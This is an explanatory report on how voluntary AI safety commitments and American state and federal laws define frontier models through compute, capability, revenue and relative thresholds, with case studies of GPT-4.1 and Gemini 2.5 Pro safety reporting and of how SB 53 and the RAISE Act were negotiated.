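# How AI safety commitments and laws define frontier models and capability thresholds, and how the definitions change

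## What a threshold definition does and how one can be written

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have a growing set of safety duties. Some come from promises the companies made, and others from laws in the European Union, California and New York. Depending on the commitment or law, a developer may have to test a model for dangerous abilities, publish the results, report serious incidents or guard the model against theft. Nearly all of these duties apply only to a defined category of AI, such as a "frontier model", a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" or a model with "High" capability in some field, so the definition determines who must comply. A frontier model, loosely, is one of the most capable models of its time. A threshold is the line in a rule or commitment that a model or company must cross before a duty applies.

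These definitions have different authors and very different legal force, but they share five parts: a defined term, a test for meeting it, a duty that follows, someone who decides whether the test is met, and a way to change the wording. An American energy law discussed in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, has all five. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act uses the term "small electric motor" but defines it too loosely to resolve every dispute. In 2010 the Department of Energy supplied a more precise test, a power output between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. Motors in that range had to meet efficiency standards. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be "small", and in 2011 a federal court sided with the department. The department therefore decides which motors count as small,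 subject to court review, and changing the wording would take a new regulation or an act of Congress.

Debates about AI thresholds mostly concern the test, but who decides and how the text can be changed matter at least as much. In a safety framework, the document in which a developer states its capability thresholds and the safeguards each one requires, the company typically writes the definition, judges whether its own model meets it, and can revise the text whenever it likes. A legislature can fix the definition in a statute or leave part of the job to an agency. *Legal Considerations* notes that agencies have more technical expertise and can revise their definitions faster, while a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court. Even so, the ordinary American procedure for agencies, which involves publishing a proposal, taking comments and answering them, can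 take from several months to several years.

### Four kinds of test

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, such as "more than 10^26 operations". It is practical because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and an outsider with access to the records can check it. The weakness, according to *Legal Considerations*, is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and each added proxy is another point where the definition can fail to serve its purpose.

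Capability thresholds skip one of those layers because they describe something a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, gives the example of a system able to provide clear instructions for synthesizing a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. According to the brief, developers use this kind of threshold more than any other in their frameworks. However, nobody can measure a capability with the certainty of an operation count, or generally measure it at all until the model exists.

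An entity threshold is based on the developer rather than the model. A law might cover only companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which would exempt a university laboratory or a start-up regardless of what it trains. Revenue is easy to verify from accounts, but it isn't necessarily related to danger. If two companies trained identical models, the law could cover only the one with higher revenue.

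The remaining kind, the relative definition, compares a model with the best current models rather than with a fixed figure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a general-purpose model or system as frontier if it is at most a year behind the best performance yet achieved. Such a definition stays current without amendment. But a developer has to know what its competitors can do to tell whether its own model qualifies, and somebody has to choose how to measure performance. Models also lose frontier status as developers train better ones, so *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) gives its count of seven frontier models as of its publication in May 2026.

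Drafters have considered other tests, including a risk threshold, which would directly cap the estimated probability and severity of harm, much as aviation regulators limit the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The Frontier Model Forum regards this approach as the one most directly linked to what society cares about, but hard to carry out now because AI lacks aviation's historical data and well-understood ways of failing. *Legal Considerations* also raises the possibility of a test based on unfamiliarity, modeled on chemicals law. In the United States, a substance is "new" if it is not on a list that the Environmental Protection Agency keeps. An AI model would no longer meet the test once regulators understood it well enough.

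Most real definitions combine tests, and whether the tests are joined by *and* or *or* can matter more than the threshold values. If a law covers models above a compute threshold *or* a capability threshold, the capability test widens its coverage by adding strong models that took little compute to train. If the law joins the same tests with *and*, the capability test narrows its coverage by excluding models that are above the compute threshold but lack the capability.

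### Estimating training compute

The unit of training compute is FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which are additions, multiplications and the like on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Sexton compares the count to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. Developers can total the operations from their own records. For everyone else there is a standard approximation:

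C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts), and D is the number of training tokens (each a word or part of a word). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Running a token through the model takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes 2. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds 4.

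Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

That puts the model above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and at about an eighth of the 10^26 threshold in California and New York. If the developer stopped training at 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the European threshold. To exceed 10^26 FLOP with the original 20 trillion tokens, the model would need more than 830 billion parameters.

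The approximation fits models that use every parameter on every token. For designs that use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, N should count only the active ones. The approximation also describes only one main training run. Whether abandoned runs or later rounds of training count toward the total depends on the wording of each law.

### Rules, standards and bad fits

A lawmaker can work out what a command means before anyone acts, or leave that to a court or official afterward. The legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by this timing alone. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) gives the example of a rule that lists the hazardous substances nobody may release into the water supply, where a standard would forbid releasing "hazardous substances" and let a court decide later whether a particular substance was one. In traffic law, a limit of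 55 miles per hour is a rule, while Montana adopted a standard for daytime driving, "reasonable and prudent". *Catalogs* (Parchomovsky and Stein, 2015) mentions Montana's standard as a textbook case of the choice between the two.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules typically take more work to create, whereas standards are harder to comply with, because people must guess in advance how an adjudicator will judge their actions. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires.

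A compute threshold is almost a pure rule. A capability threshold usually requires more judgment. If the line is "serious help to a novice" in making a biological weapon, someone has to decide how much help is serious. But whether a threshold works as a rule depends on more than its wording. Kaplow points out that an open-ended command works almost like a rule if everyone knows an adjudicator will rely on a particular government study. By the same reasoning, a capability threshold becomes a rule once everyone knows which test will decide it and what score counts.

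Kaplow's analysis gives reasons to use either rules or standards for frontier AI. A detailed rule is most worth writing when it will govern many acts, and only a few companies train frontier models, which favors standards. But a company about to spend a very large sum on a training run has good reason to want its duties settled first, which favors rules. Advance notice seems decisive for duties that begin during training, but it matters much less for duties that begin at release, when the developer has a finished model to test.

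Precise rules fit their purposes imperfectly. The philosopher of law Frederick Schauer treats a rule as a generalization that serves a purpose, and generalizations have exceptions. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but as Schauer (1991) observes in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, it inevitably excludes some responsible fifteen-year-olds and admits some reckless adults. The first error is over-inclusion, where a rule covers cases it was not meant for, and the second is under-inclusion, where it misses cases it was meant for. The Frontier Model Forum describes the same problem with compute thresholds. A threshold set at some number of operations may leave evaluators with many large models that can do nothing harmful and omit a smaller one that can.

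For Schauer, letting officials ignore a rule whenever it misfires amounts to not having a rule. A generalization is a rule only to the extent that people follow it even where it fits badly. A police officer who may ticket anyone driving above 55 miles per hour, for example, is not supposed to decide that 60 was safe today. Schauer also observes that making an exception to a rule often seems a smaller step than extending it. If a restaurant has a "No dogs allowed" rule, admitting a well-behaved guide dog seems a modest exception, while extending the rule to bears and pigs looks more like making new law. He does not claim this always holds, since it depends on how one ranks the errors that officials can make. Still, it suggests that an AI regulator will find it easier to exempt a harmless large model than to regulate a dangerous small one, unless the text expressly gives it that power.

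A definition's wording can also create doubt. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases", and that people keep inventing things that fall in the penumbra. Logic cannot classify these cases, so someone has to take responsibility for deciding them, with some view of what the rule ought to achieve.

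His colleague and critic Lon Fuller thought even the core was less settled than this. Suppose local patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense of the word. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains Fuller's point as being that nobody can tell whether the rule applies without knowing its purpose. Arguments over AI thresholds often follow this pattern, with a developer relying on the wording and a critic on the purpose.

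Hart also wrote that a bad judge might take the standard case of a vehicle, pick out some features (it runs on land, carries a person, propels itself) and treat them as necessary and sufficient everywhere. That judge would ban an electric toy car and allow a bicycle. A legislature that writes 10^26 FLOP into a statute does something similar on purpose. It takes one feature of the models that worried people at the time, their enormous training runs, and uses it to decide every later case. The legislature gains certainty about the number, but doubtful cases then arise over the neighboring words, such as "trained".

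### Three forms of drift

What a term covers can change over time, and this definitional drift takes three forms, which the park sign can illustrate. The council may change the text by adding "except bicycles". A new warden may read the same sign differently and turn away electric wheelchairs that the old warden let in. Or someone may invent the electric scooter, and the warden then has to decide whether a sign painted decades earlier covers it.

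In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon became fast enough to qualify, even though the definition had not changed. *Legal Considerations* relates that the Clinton administration repeatedly raised the threshold to protect American manufacturers, until the unit of measurement itself became outdated. Raising the threshold then no longer helped, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best".

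A definition can also change when courts interpret it differently, and such changes are harder to trace. The court that upheld the 3-horsepower limit for small electric motors relied on a doctrine that required judges to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court has since abandoned that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. A court hearing the same dispute now would choose for itself between the department's reading and the manufacturers', so the definition of "small" could narrow without Congress amending the statute.

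A relative definition is meant to cover different models as technology advances, so a model leaves the category when better ones overtake it. Under a fixed compute threshold, technology also changes which models are covered, but as a side effect. Cheaper computing can let more developers cross the threshold with models that are no longer remarkable, while better training methods can produce highly capable models that stay below it.

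## The voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024 and their relative definitions

On July 21, 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments on AI safety at the White House. Ten months later, sixteen companies agreed to a different set at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Both sets are voluntary and use relative definitions.

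### The White House wording

The White House commitments cover testing, security, reporting and research. For example, the companies agreed to red-team their models, which means having people attack a model to find its flaws, and to guard unreleased model weights, the trained numbers a thief would need to copy the model. They also agreed to publish a report for every "significant" new public release, with the results of safety evaluations, the model's limitations and its effects on society.

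A scope clause makes these commitments much narrower than they look. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of models they would have to surpass. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), omits the clause, so anyone who read only the fact sheet would have thought the companies had promised to test all their AI systems before release. The think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out three days later that the commitments left out new systems that were only as capable as GPT-4 and, apparently, narrow-purpose systems.

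The word "current" is ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the named models set a fixed threshold. As the technology improves, more models exceed it, until the commitments cover small, cheap models that nobody would call frontier. If "current" means the date of each release, the named models are only examples, which become outdated once a model surpasses GPT-4, and the commitments cover a new model only if it surpasses every model already released.

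Using the release date fits the word "frontier" better, but then the commitments cover very little. Only one developer can be ahead at a time, and a company that releases a close second to the best model does not have to report on it. Companies also promised to protect unreleased weights only for models in scope, so a company's unreleased model could drop out of scope when a competitor releases something stronger, even though it would be just as valuable to a thief.

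Naming models makes some cases easy to classify. In an update for the UK's AI Safety Summit of 2023, OpenAI described its red-teaming of DALL-E 3, a new image generator, as within the scope of its voluntary commitments. There was little room for dispute because the list of named models included DALL-E 2. It is harder to classify a model that is better than GPT-4 at programming but worse at other tasks, because the drafters gave no measure of "overall" power.

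The September 2023 version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) drops the list and instead covers models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". The threshold therefore depends on the company. A developer that trails its competitors has to test and report on every model that beats its own previous best, even if the competitors passed that level a year ago. A leading company can release any number of models slightly weaker than its best without having to report on them. It is also unclear what the clause requires of a company releasing its first model, which has no earlier model to beat.

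Neither version has an enforcement mechanism. The law firm Proskauer noted this about the July text in *Busy Week in AI* (2023), but added that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, might investigate a company that falsely claimed to comply. The scope clause could then matter a great deal, because a company that published no report on a model would have broken its promise only if the model was in scope. OpenAI reproduced the July clause on its website, in *Moving AI governance forward*, so it could point to the limit as part of its public promise.

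### The Seoul wording

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 set a lower bar. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) defines frontier AI as highly capable, general-purpose AI that can do many kinds of work and whose abilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. Because a model only has to match the most advanced ones, several developers can be at the frontier at once. The definition is narrower in one respect, because it covers only general-purpose AI, which probably excludes an image generator such as DALL-E 3.

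The Seoul definition names no models, so it has no list to become outdated. But it leaves signatories to decide how close a model must come to count as a match. The definition that Brundage and colleagues use for auditing, by contrast, allows a lag of up to a year.

To illustrate the differences, suppose that a single score could measure overall capability and that the best released models from companies A, B and C score 100, 90 and 60. Suppose also that "current" in both White House texts means the date of release.

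| New release | White House, July 2023 | White House, September 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A releases a model scoring 105 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| B releases a model scoring 98 | Not covered | Covered | Covered if 98 counts as a match |
| A releases a cheaper model scoring 97 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if 97 counts as a match |
| C releases a model scoring 70 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

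Under the September wording, C must report a model that scores 70, but A does not have to report one that scores 97. If the purpose is to find dangerous models, the clause is both too broad and too narrow. The Seoul wording serves that purpose better, but it relies on a vague word.

A model that meets the Seoul definition falls under the commitments, but what the company must then do depends on further thresholds, which it sets itself. Under paragraph II, these mark the point at which severe risks from a model would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. A company can define them by what a model can do, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or how people will use the model. It must set them with input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", explain how it chose them and give specific examples. If it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds, it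 promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

That promise looks strong, but the commitments set no minimum standard for thresholds, so a company that sets its own high enough will rarely have to act on it. Signatories can also change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons. Governments wanted more uniformity, and by the end of the summit 27 nations had agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including help with building biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. In the meantime, the companies had to publish their own thresholds in safety frameworks by the next summit, in France.

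### Was GPT-4.1 a frontier model?

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, at first only to developers who build products on its models. It did not publish a system card, the report on capabilities, tests and safeguards that usually comes with its releases. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), a company spokesperson said there would be no separate card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, Fortune, 2025) reported the company's reasoning that GPT-4.1 was outperformed on many benchmarks by its o3 and o4-mini models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Two months before the release, in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI had reaffirmed the pledges it made at earlier summits, including Seoul.

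OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with its own best models, which is almost exactly the test in the September 2023 White House text. Its position is also defensible under the July text, if "current" means the date of release. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks earlier and claimed that it led common benchmarks by a wide margin, so GPT-4.1 was unlikely to be more powerful than the industry frontier. OpenAI did not release o3 and o4-mini until two days after GPT-4.1, but this probably makes no difference to the result, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was already available.

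The Seoul definition is less favorable to OpenAI, because a model only has to match the most advanced models, and the definition doesn't specify how many "capabilities" it must match. GPT-4.1 had improved most visibly at programming. It scored 21.4 points higher than the older GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software problems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*. If matching the most advanced models in one important field is enough, GPT-4.1 could qualify, depending on how its programming score compared with theirs. OpenAI's benchmark comparison suggests that it wouldn't qualify if it had to match them in every field.

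The case against OpenAI rests more on the purpose of system cards. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. Kahn and Nolan observed that OpenAI's safety evaluation of GPT-4o had found certain risks below the level at which the company would withhold a model. A more capable model might have exceeded that level, and without a report, outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1 did.

OpenAI could fairly answer that it published a report on o3 and o4-mini, and that tests of a stronger model roughly show the most a weaker one can do. This argument is reasonable for capabilities but much weaker for safeguards, since a less capable model can still be easier to trick. Jurinčić, an outside tester whose team had examined GPT-4.1 for security problems, told CyberScoop that he expected many businesses to switch to it from GPT-4o, partly because OpenAI's marketing kept comparing the two. Those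 businesses would have moved from a model with a published safety evaluation to one without.

OpenAI kept to its decision in April and later added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, where many more people could use it. OpenAI has the stronger argument about the wording of the White House commitments, though its critics have a good point about their purpose. No official or court was responsible for deciding between them, so OpenAI's own classification settled the matter.

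### When did Google deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro?

The frontier test was easy to apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google advertised the model as the best available, and in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025), Nolan and Kahn judged that it almost certainly fell within the scope of the White House commitments. The dispute was over when a model counts as deployed and what its developer must then publish.

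Google released the model on March 25, 2025, as "experimental" and without a model card, its name for a system card. On April 3 Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said there was no card because the release was experimental. She said Google uses such releases to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it before the production launch, when it publishes the card. However, TIME reported that days before Doshi's explanation, Google had given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

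Google published a short model card on April 16, 22 days after the release, along with a version of the model it now labeled a "preview". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the documentation "meager" and suggested that Google might not have finished its safety testing. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and said it would publish a fuller report once per "model family". Bankston also worried that under this policy Google might not report separately on versions it had trained further for tasks such as cybersecurity, even though these can behave quite differently from the original.

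On April 28 Google added a 17-page document detailing specific evaluations. Google had found "significant" improvements in areas including hacking, though none were dangerous yet. The document mentioned outside testers without naming them.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. The campaign group behind it, PauseAI UK, now lists 63 signatories on its page for *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), including members of the House of Lords and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories argued that once anyone on the internet can use a model, the company has deployed it "in every meaningful sense", whatever it calls the release. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outsiders, among them the British government's AI Security Institute, had checked its models,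 including Gemini 2.5.

The Seoul text does not define "deploying". The parliamentarians use the word in its ordinary sense, and it is hard to see how a model that Google had given to all its free users could count as a limited trial. But this only partly supports their case, because Paragraph I requires a company to assess risks before deploying a model, and Google maintained that it had done so. The paragraph does not require the company to publish the assessment by then, and it does not always require outside testing, since companies need only consider external evaluations "as appropriate". In its background document, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI itself alleges only that Google violated the "spirit" of this paragraph.

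The signatories also promised at Seoul to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations, but neither that promise nor the White House text sets a deadline. The White House text requires reports for all significant "public releases", a phrase that fits a free rollout more obviously than "deploying" does. A company that publishes its report three weeks after release does not clearly breach the wording of either text, but the delay defeats much of the purpose because people are already using the model before they can read about its risks.

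The critics' best case rests on paragraph VIII, in which companies promise to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models. Journalists asked Google in April whether the British or American government institutes had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it did not answer. PauseAI calls this an explicit violation. Google could not easily cite commercial secrecy, because the exception for sensitive information is in paragraph VII, which covers transparency about paragraphs I to VI. Its best defense would be that paragraph VIII requires only a general account of how a company works with outsiders, not disclosure for each model. The wording allows this reading, but it makes the promise far less useful to anyone deciding whether to trust a particular model.

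Google did not say publicly who had tested the model until August, five months after its March 25 release. It then told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The institute had received access only after the release. Google's statement did not define deployment as the moment when a model becomes publicly accessible or set a fixed timetable for safety reports, both of which the parliamentarians had requested.

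### Other companies' records and the commitments in 2026

Other companies' safety reports were also late, missing or brief. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish the safety report for Deep Research, a tool it released in February 2025. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had still not published any report for it when the parliamentarians' letter came out at the end of August. Meta did publish a card for Llama 4, but Nolan (2025) noted in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that it was about as brief as Google's.

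Four major developers also agreed at the 2023 summit in Britain to let governments test their models before deployment, but three of them had yet to provide that access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. These examples come from journalists and campaigners, who look hardest at prominent releases, so they don't give a compliance rate. They do show that several of the best-known signatories treated a report as something they could publish after the model was in use.

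The two sets of commitments have different provisions for when they end. The companies intended the White House commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The clause does not specify whose regulations count, so a developer could argue that a state law has replaced its promises. But a law about catastrophic risks might not cover substantially the same issues, because the commitments also include marking AI-generated images and researching bias. The Trump administration's repeal of a Biden-era executive order on AI did not end the commitments, because they are the companies' own promises.

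The Seoul commitments have no expiry date, and the UK government added more signatories in February 2025. During the 2024 election campaign, Peter Kyle, who then became the British technology secretary, said he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, but by early 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for regulation. The commitments are not backed by law, so they still depend on how each company interprets "frontier" and "deploying".

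Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Hassabis, the chief executive to whom the parliamentarians had written, called for something stronger. He wants the United States to create a body that could vet the most advanced models from any country and, if the dangers grow, organize a slowdown across the industry. That body would need its own definition of "most advanced" and, if it is to screen models before release, of "release" as well.

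## The 10^26 figure in United States law

American lawmakers have mostly used a number, usually 10^26 operations of training compute, where the voluntary commitments used the word "frontier". That threshold would have settled some of the disputes over those commitments on different grounds. For example, OpenAI maintained that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model because its other models outperformed it. Under California's current law, whether GPT-4.1 counts depends only on whether OpenAI used more than 10^26 operations to train it.

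### From an interim figure to state law

The 10^26 figure began as an interim threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order required developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report to the federal government on their training runs, security and red-teaming results. It described these models as large general models that perform well at tasks posing serious risks to national security or public health, and directed the Secretary of Commerce to set the technical conditions for reporting. Until the secretary did so, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was primarily biological sequences.

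President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. By then, California legislators had already used its general threshold, but not its separate threshold for biology models. A specialized biology model trained with 10^24 operations would have been well above the federal threshold for such models, but it is far below the threshold that California later enacted.

California's first attempt, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 of 2024, added a price. In its final version, a "covered model" needed more than 10^26 operations of training compute *and* a training cost above $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. If p is the price of one operation, the two tests together amount to a threshold of

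T = max(10^26, $100 million ÷ p)

Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 1.44 × 10^18 per hour. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the run costs about $139 million, which is above the $100 million cost floor, so the compute figure determines whether the law applies. At $1 an hour, the run costs only about $69 million, and a developer could use up to 1.44 × 10^26 operations before the law applied. The cost floor would therefore have raised the compute threshold as computing became cheaper, without an amendment.

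SB 1047 also had a rule for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, usually for a narrower purpose. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became responsible for the result as its developer only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Otherwise, the result was a "derivative" of the original model, and the original developer had to consider its risks.

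The bill would have let officials change the compute figure starting in 2027. In an earlier version, the California Legislature's *CA SB1047*, a new Frontier Model Division would have issued regulations each year to update the definition. A later version, *SB 1047*, gave the job to the state's Government Operations Agency, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. The $100 million floor would have stayed in the statute.

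Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also wanted a framework that could keep pace with the technology. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reproduces part of his veto message.

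Newsom then convened a working group of academics and policy experts. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) agreed that no single threshold metric suits every purpose. They recommended that policymakers be able to update the figures and "to change the metrics altogether". Arnold and Bernardo (2025), responding to the group's draft in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, commended it for recognizing that different policies need different criteria for inclusion. A law on discrimination by algorithms, for example, concerns different systems and companies from a law on catastrophic risk.

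Wiener's second bill, SB 53, nevertheless kept 10^26, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois has since enacted SB 315. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the New York and Illinois laws as frameworks that SB 53 inspired.

| Text | Model test | Cost or revenue test | Fine-tuned and distilled models | Who may update the definition |
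|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | No separate rule | Secretary of Commerce |
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed 2024) | More than 10^26 operations | Training cost above $100 million | Fine-tuning counts separately at 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million; no rule on distillation | Government Operations Agency, with a new board's approval |
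| SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Fine-tuning counts toward the total; no rule on distillation | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | Training cost above $100 million | Includes distilled models with a compute cost above $5 million | Legislature |
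| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Fine-tuning counts toward the total; no rule on distillation | Legislature; the Department of Financial Services can make rules on implementation |

Scope alone does not easily explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, since SB 53 also covers only models with enormous training runs. The bills differ mainly in the duties they impose. SB 1047 would have required audits and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whereas SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a good reason for flexible duties, but a fixed number still determines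 who owes them, and Newsom's objection about small, dangerous models applies equally to that number.

Michigan's House Bill 4668 would use spending instead of a compute figure. An entity would have to meet two tests, $100 million over the past year and $5 million on one model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. The foundation worries that another five or ten states could each adopt their own definition, and suggests that states follow the same national and international standards to avoid this.

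### What legislators bargained away

The July 8, 2025 text of SB 53 defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained, or started training, at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening start-ups, and by September legislators had raised it to $500 million.

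The higher figure looks like a simple concession, but legislators also created a second tier. Under the committee's July amendments, a company with revenue below the line had no duties as a large developer. The enacted law has a category of "frontier developer" with no revenue test, and a "large frontier developer" is one whose revenue exceeds $500 million. The effect on three companies that have each trained a model above 10^26 operations would be:

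| Company's annual revenue | Text of July 8 | After the July committee amendments | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Full duties | No duties | Lighter duties |
| $300 million | Full duties | Full duties | Lighter duties |
| $2 billion | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |

The concession went to mid-sized companies. The smallest took on some modest duties that the July amendments had not imposed. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new frontier model, covering details such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state and not make false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* describes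 California's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, as applying to large frontier developers, so the $500 million figure also determines who can be fined.

The $500 million revenue threshold has some odd consequences. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts a developer's gross revenue in the preceding calendar year together with that of its "affiliates", meaning companies that control it, that it controls or that share a controller with it. The revenue need not come from AI. A small frontier laboratory owned by a supermarket chain with revenue above $500 million would therefore count as a large frontier developer, while an independent one that had raised billions of dollars from investors but sold nothing would not. A frontier developer whose revenue first passed $500 million in March would not become a large frontier developer until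 the following January.

Another September change may matter more than the revenue figure, though it got less attention. In the July text, the compute test determined which companies were covered, and a covered company had duties for its foundation models generally, including those below 10^26. The enacted law applies the test to each model. If a company releases a flagship trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and a smaller model trained with 4 × 10^25, it now has to publish a transparency report only on the flagship. The July text would have required a report on both, though the company could have explained in its safety protocol why it excluded certain models as posing no material catastrophic risk. The July approach came closer to meeting Newsom's objection, at least for smaller models from big developers.

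The July text of SB 53 also defined "dangerous capability", with a list that included evading human control and giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. Legislators moved a narrower version of the list into the definition of "catastrophic risk", which now requires a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. SB 53 therefore still refers to capabilities, but they do not determine which models it covers. A large frontier developer, which is one that meets the law's compute and revenue tests, must define its own capability thresholds in its framework.

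Legislators also removed the Attorney General's power to update the definition of "large developer" by regulation. The July text required the Attorney General to consider an update by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The enacted law instead requires the Department of Technology to make recommendations to the Legislature. The committee's September analysis lists this change, the higher revenue figure and the loss of mandatory audits among the ways legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed it, while the AI developer Anthropic supported it.

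Most of the bargaining over New York's RAISE Act took place after the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version, like SB 1047, combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a $100 million training cost. It also counted any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the compute cost exceeded $5 million. Distillation means training a new model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of an existing one. New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will pass agreed "chapter amendments" in the next session. Governor Hochul signed the act on that basis on December 19, 2025, and the amendments became law in March 2026. They removed the training-cost requirement and the distillation provision, and adopted California's definitions almost word for word.

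Dropping the cost floor widened the definition of a frontier model, because a run of 10^26 operations now counts however cheap it becomes, while dropping distillation narrowed it. Suppose a developer spends $8 million and 5 × 10^24 operations on distilling its flagship into a fast, cheap model that most of its customers then use. The original act would have treated the distilled model as a frontier model, but the amended act does not, because the distillation used only a twentieth of the threshold compute.

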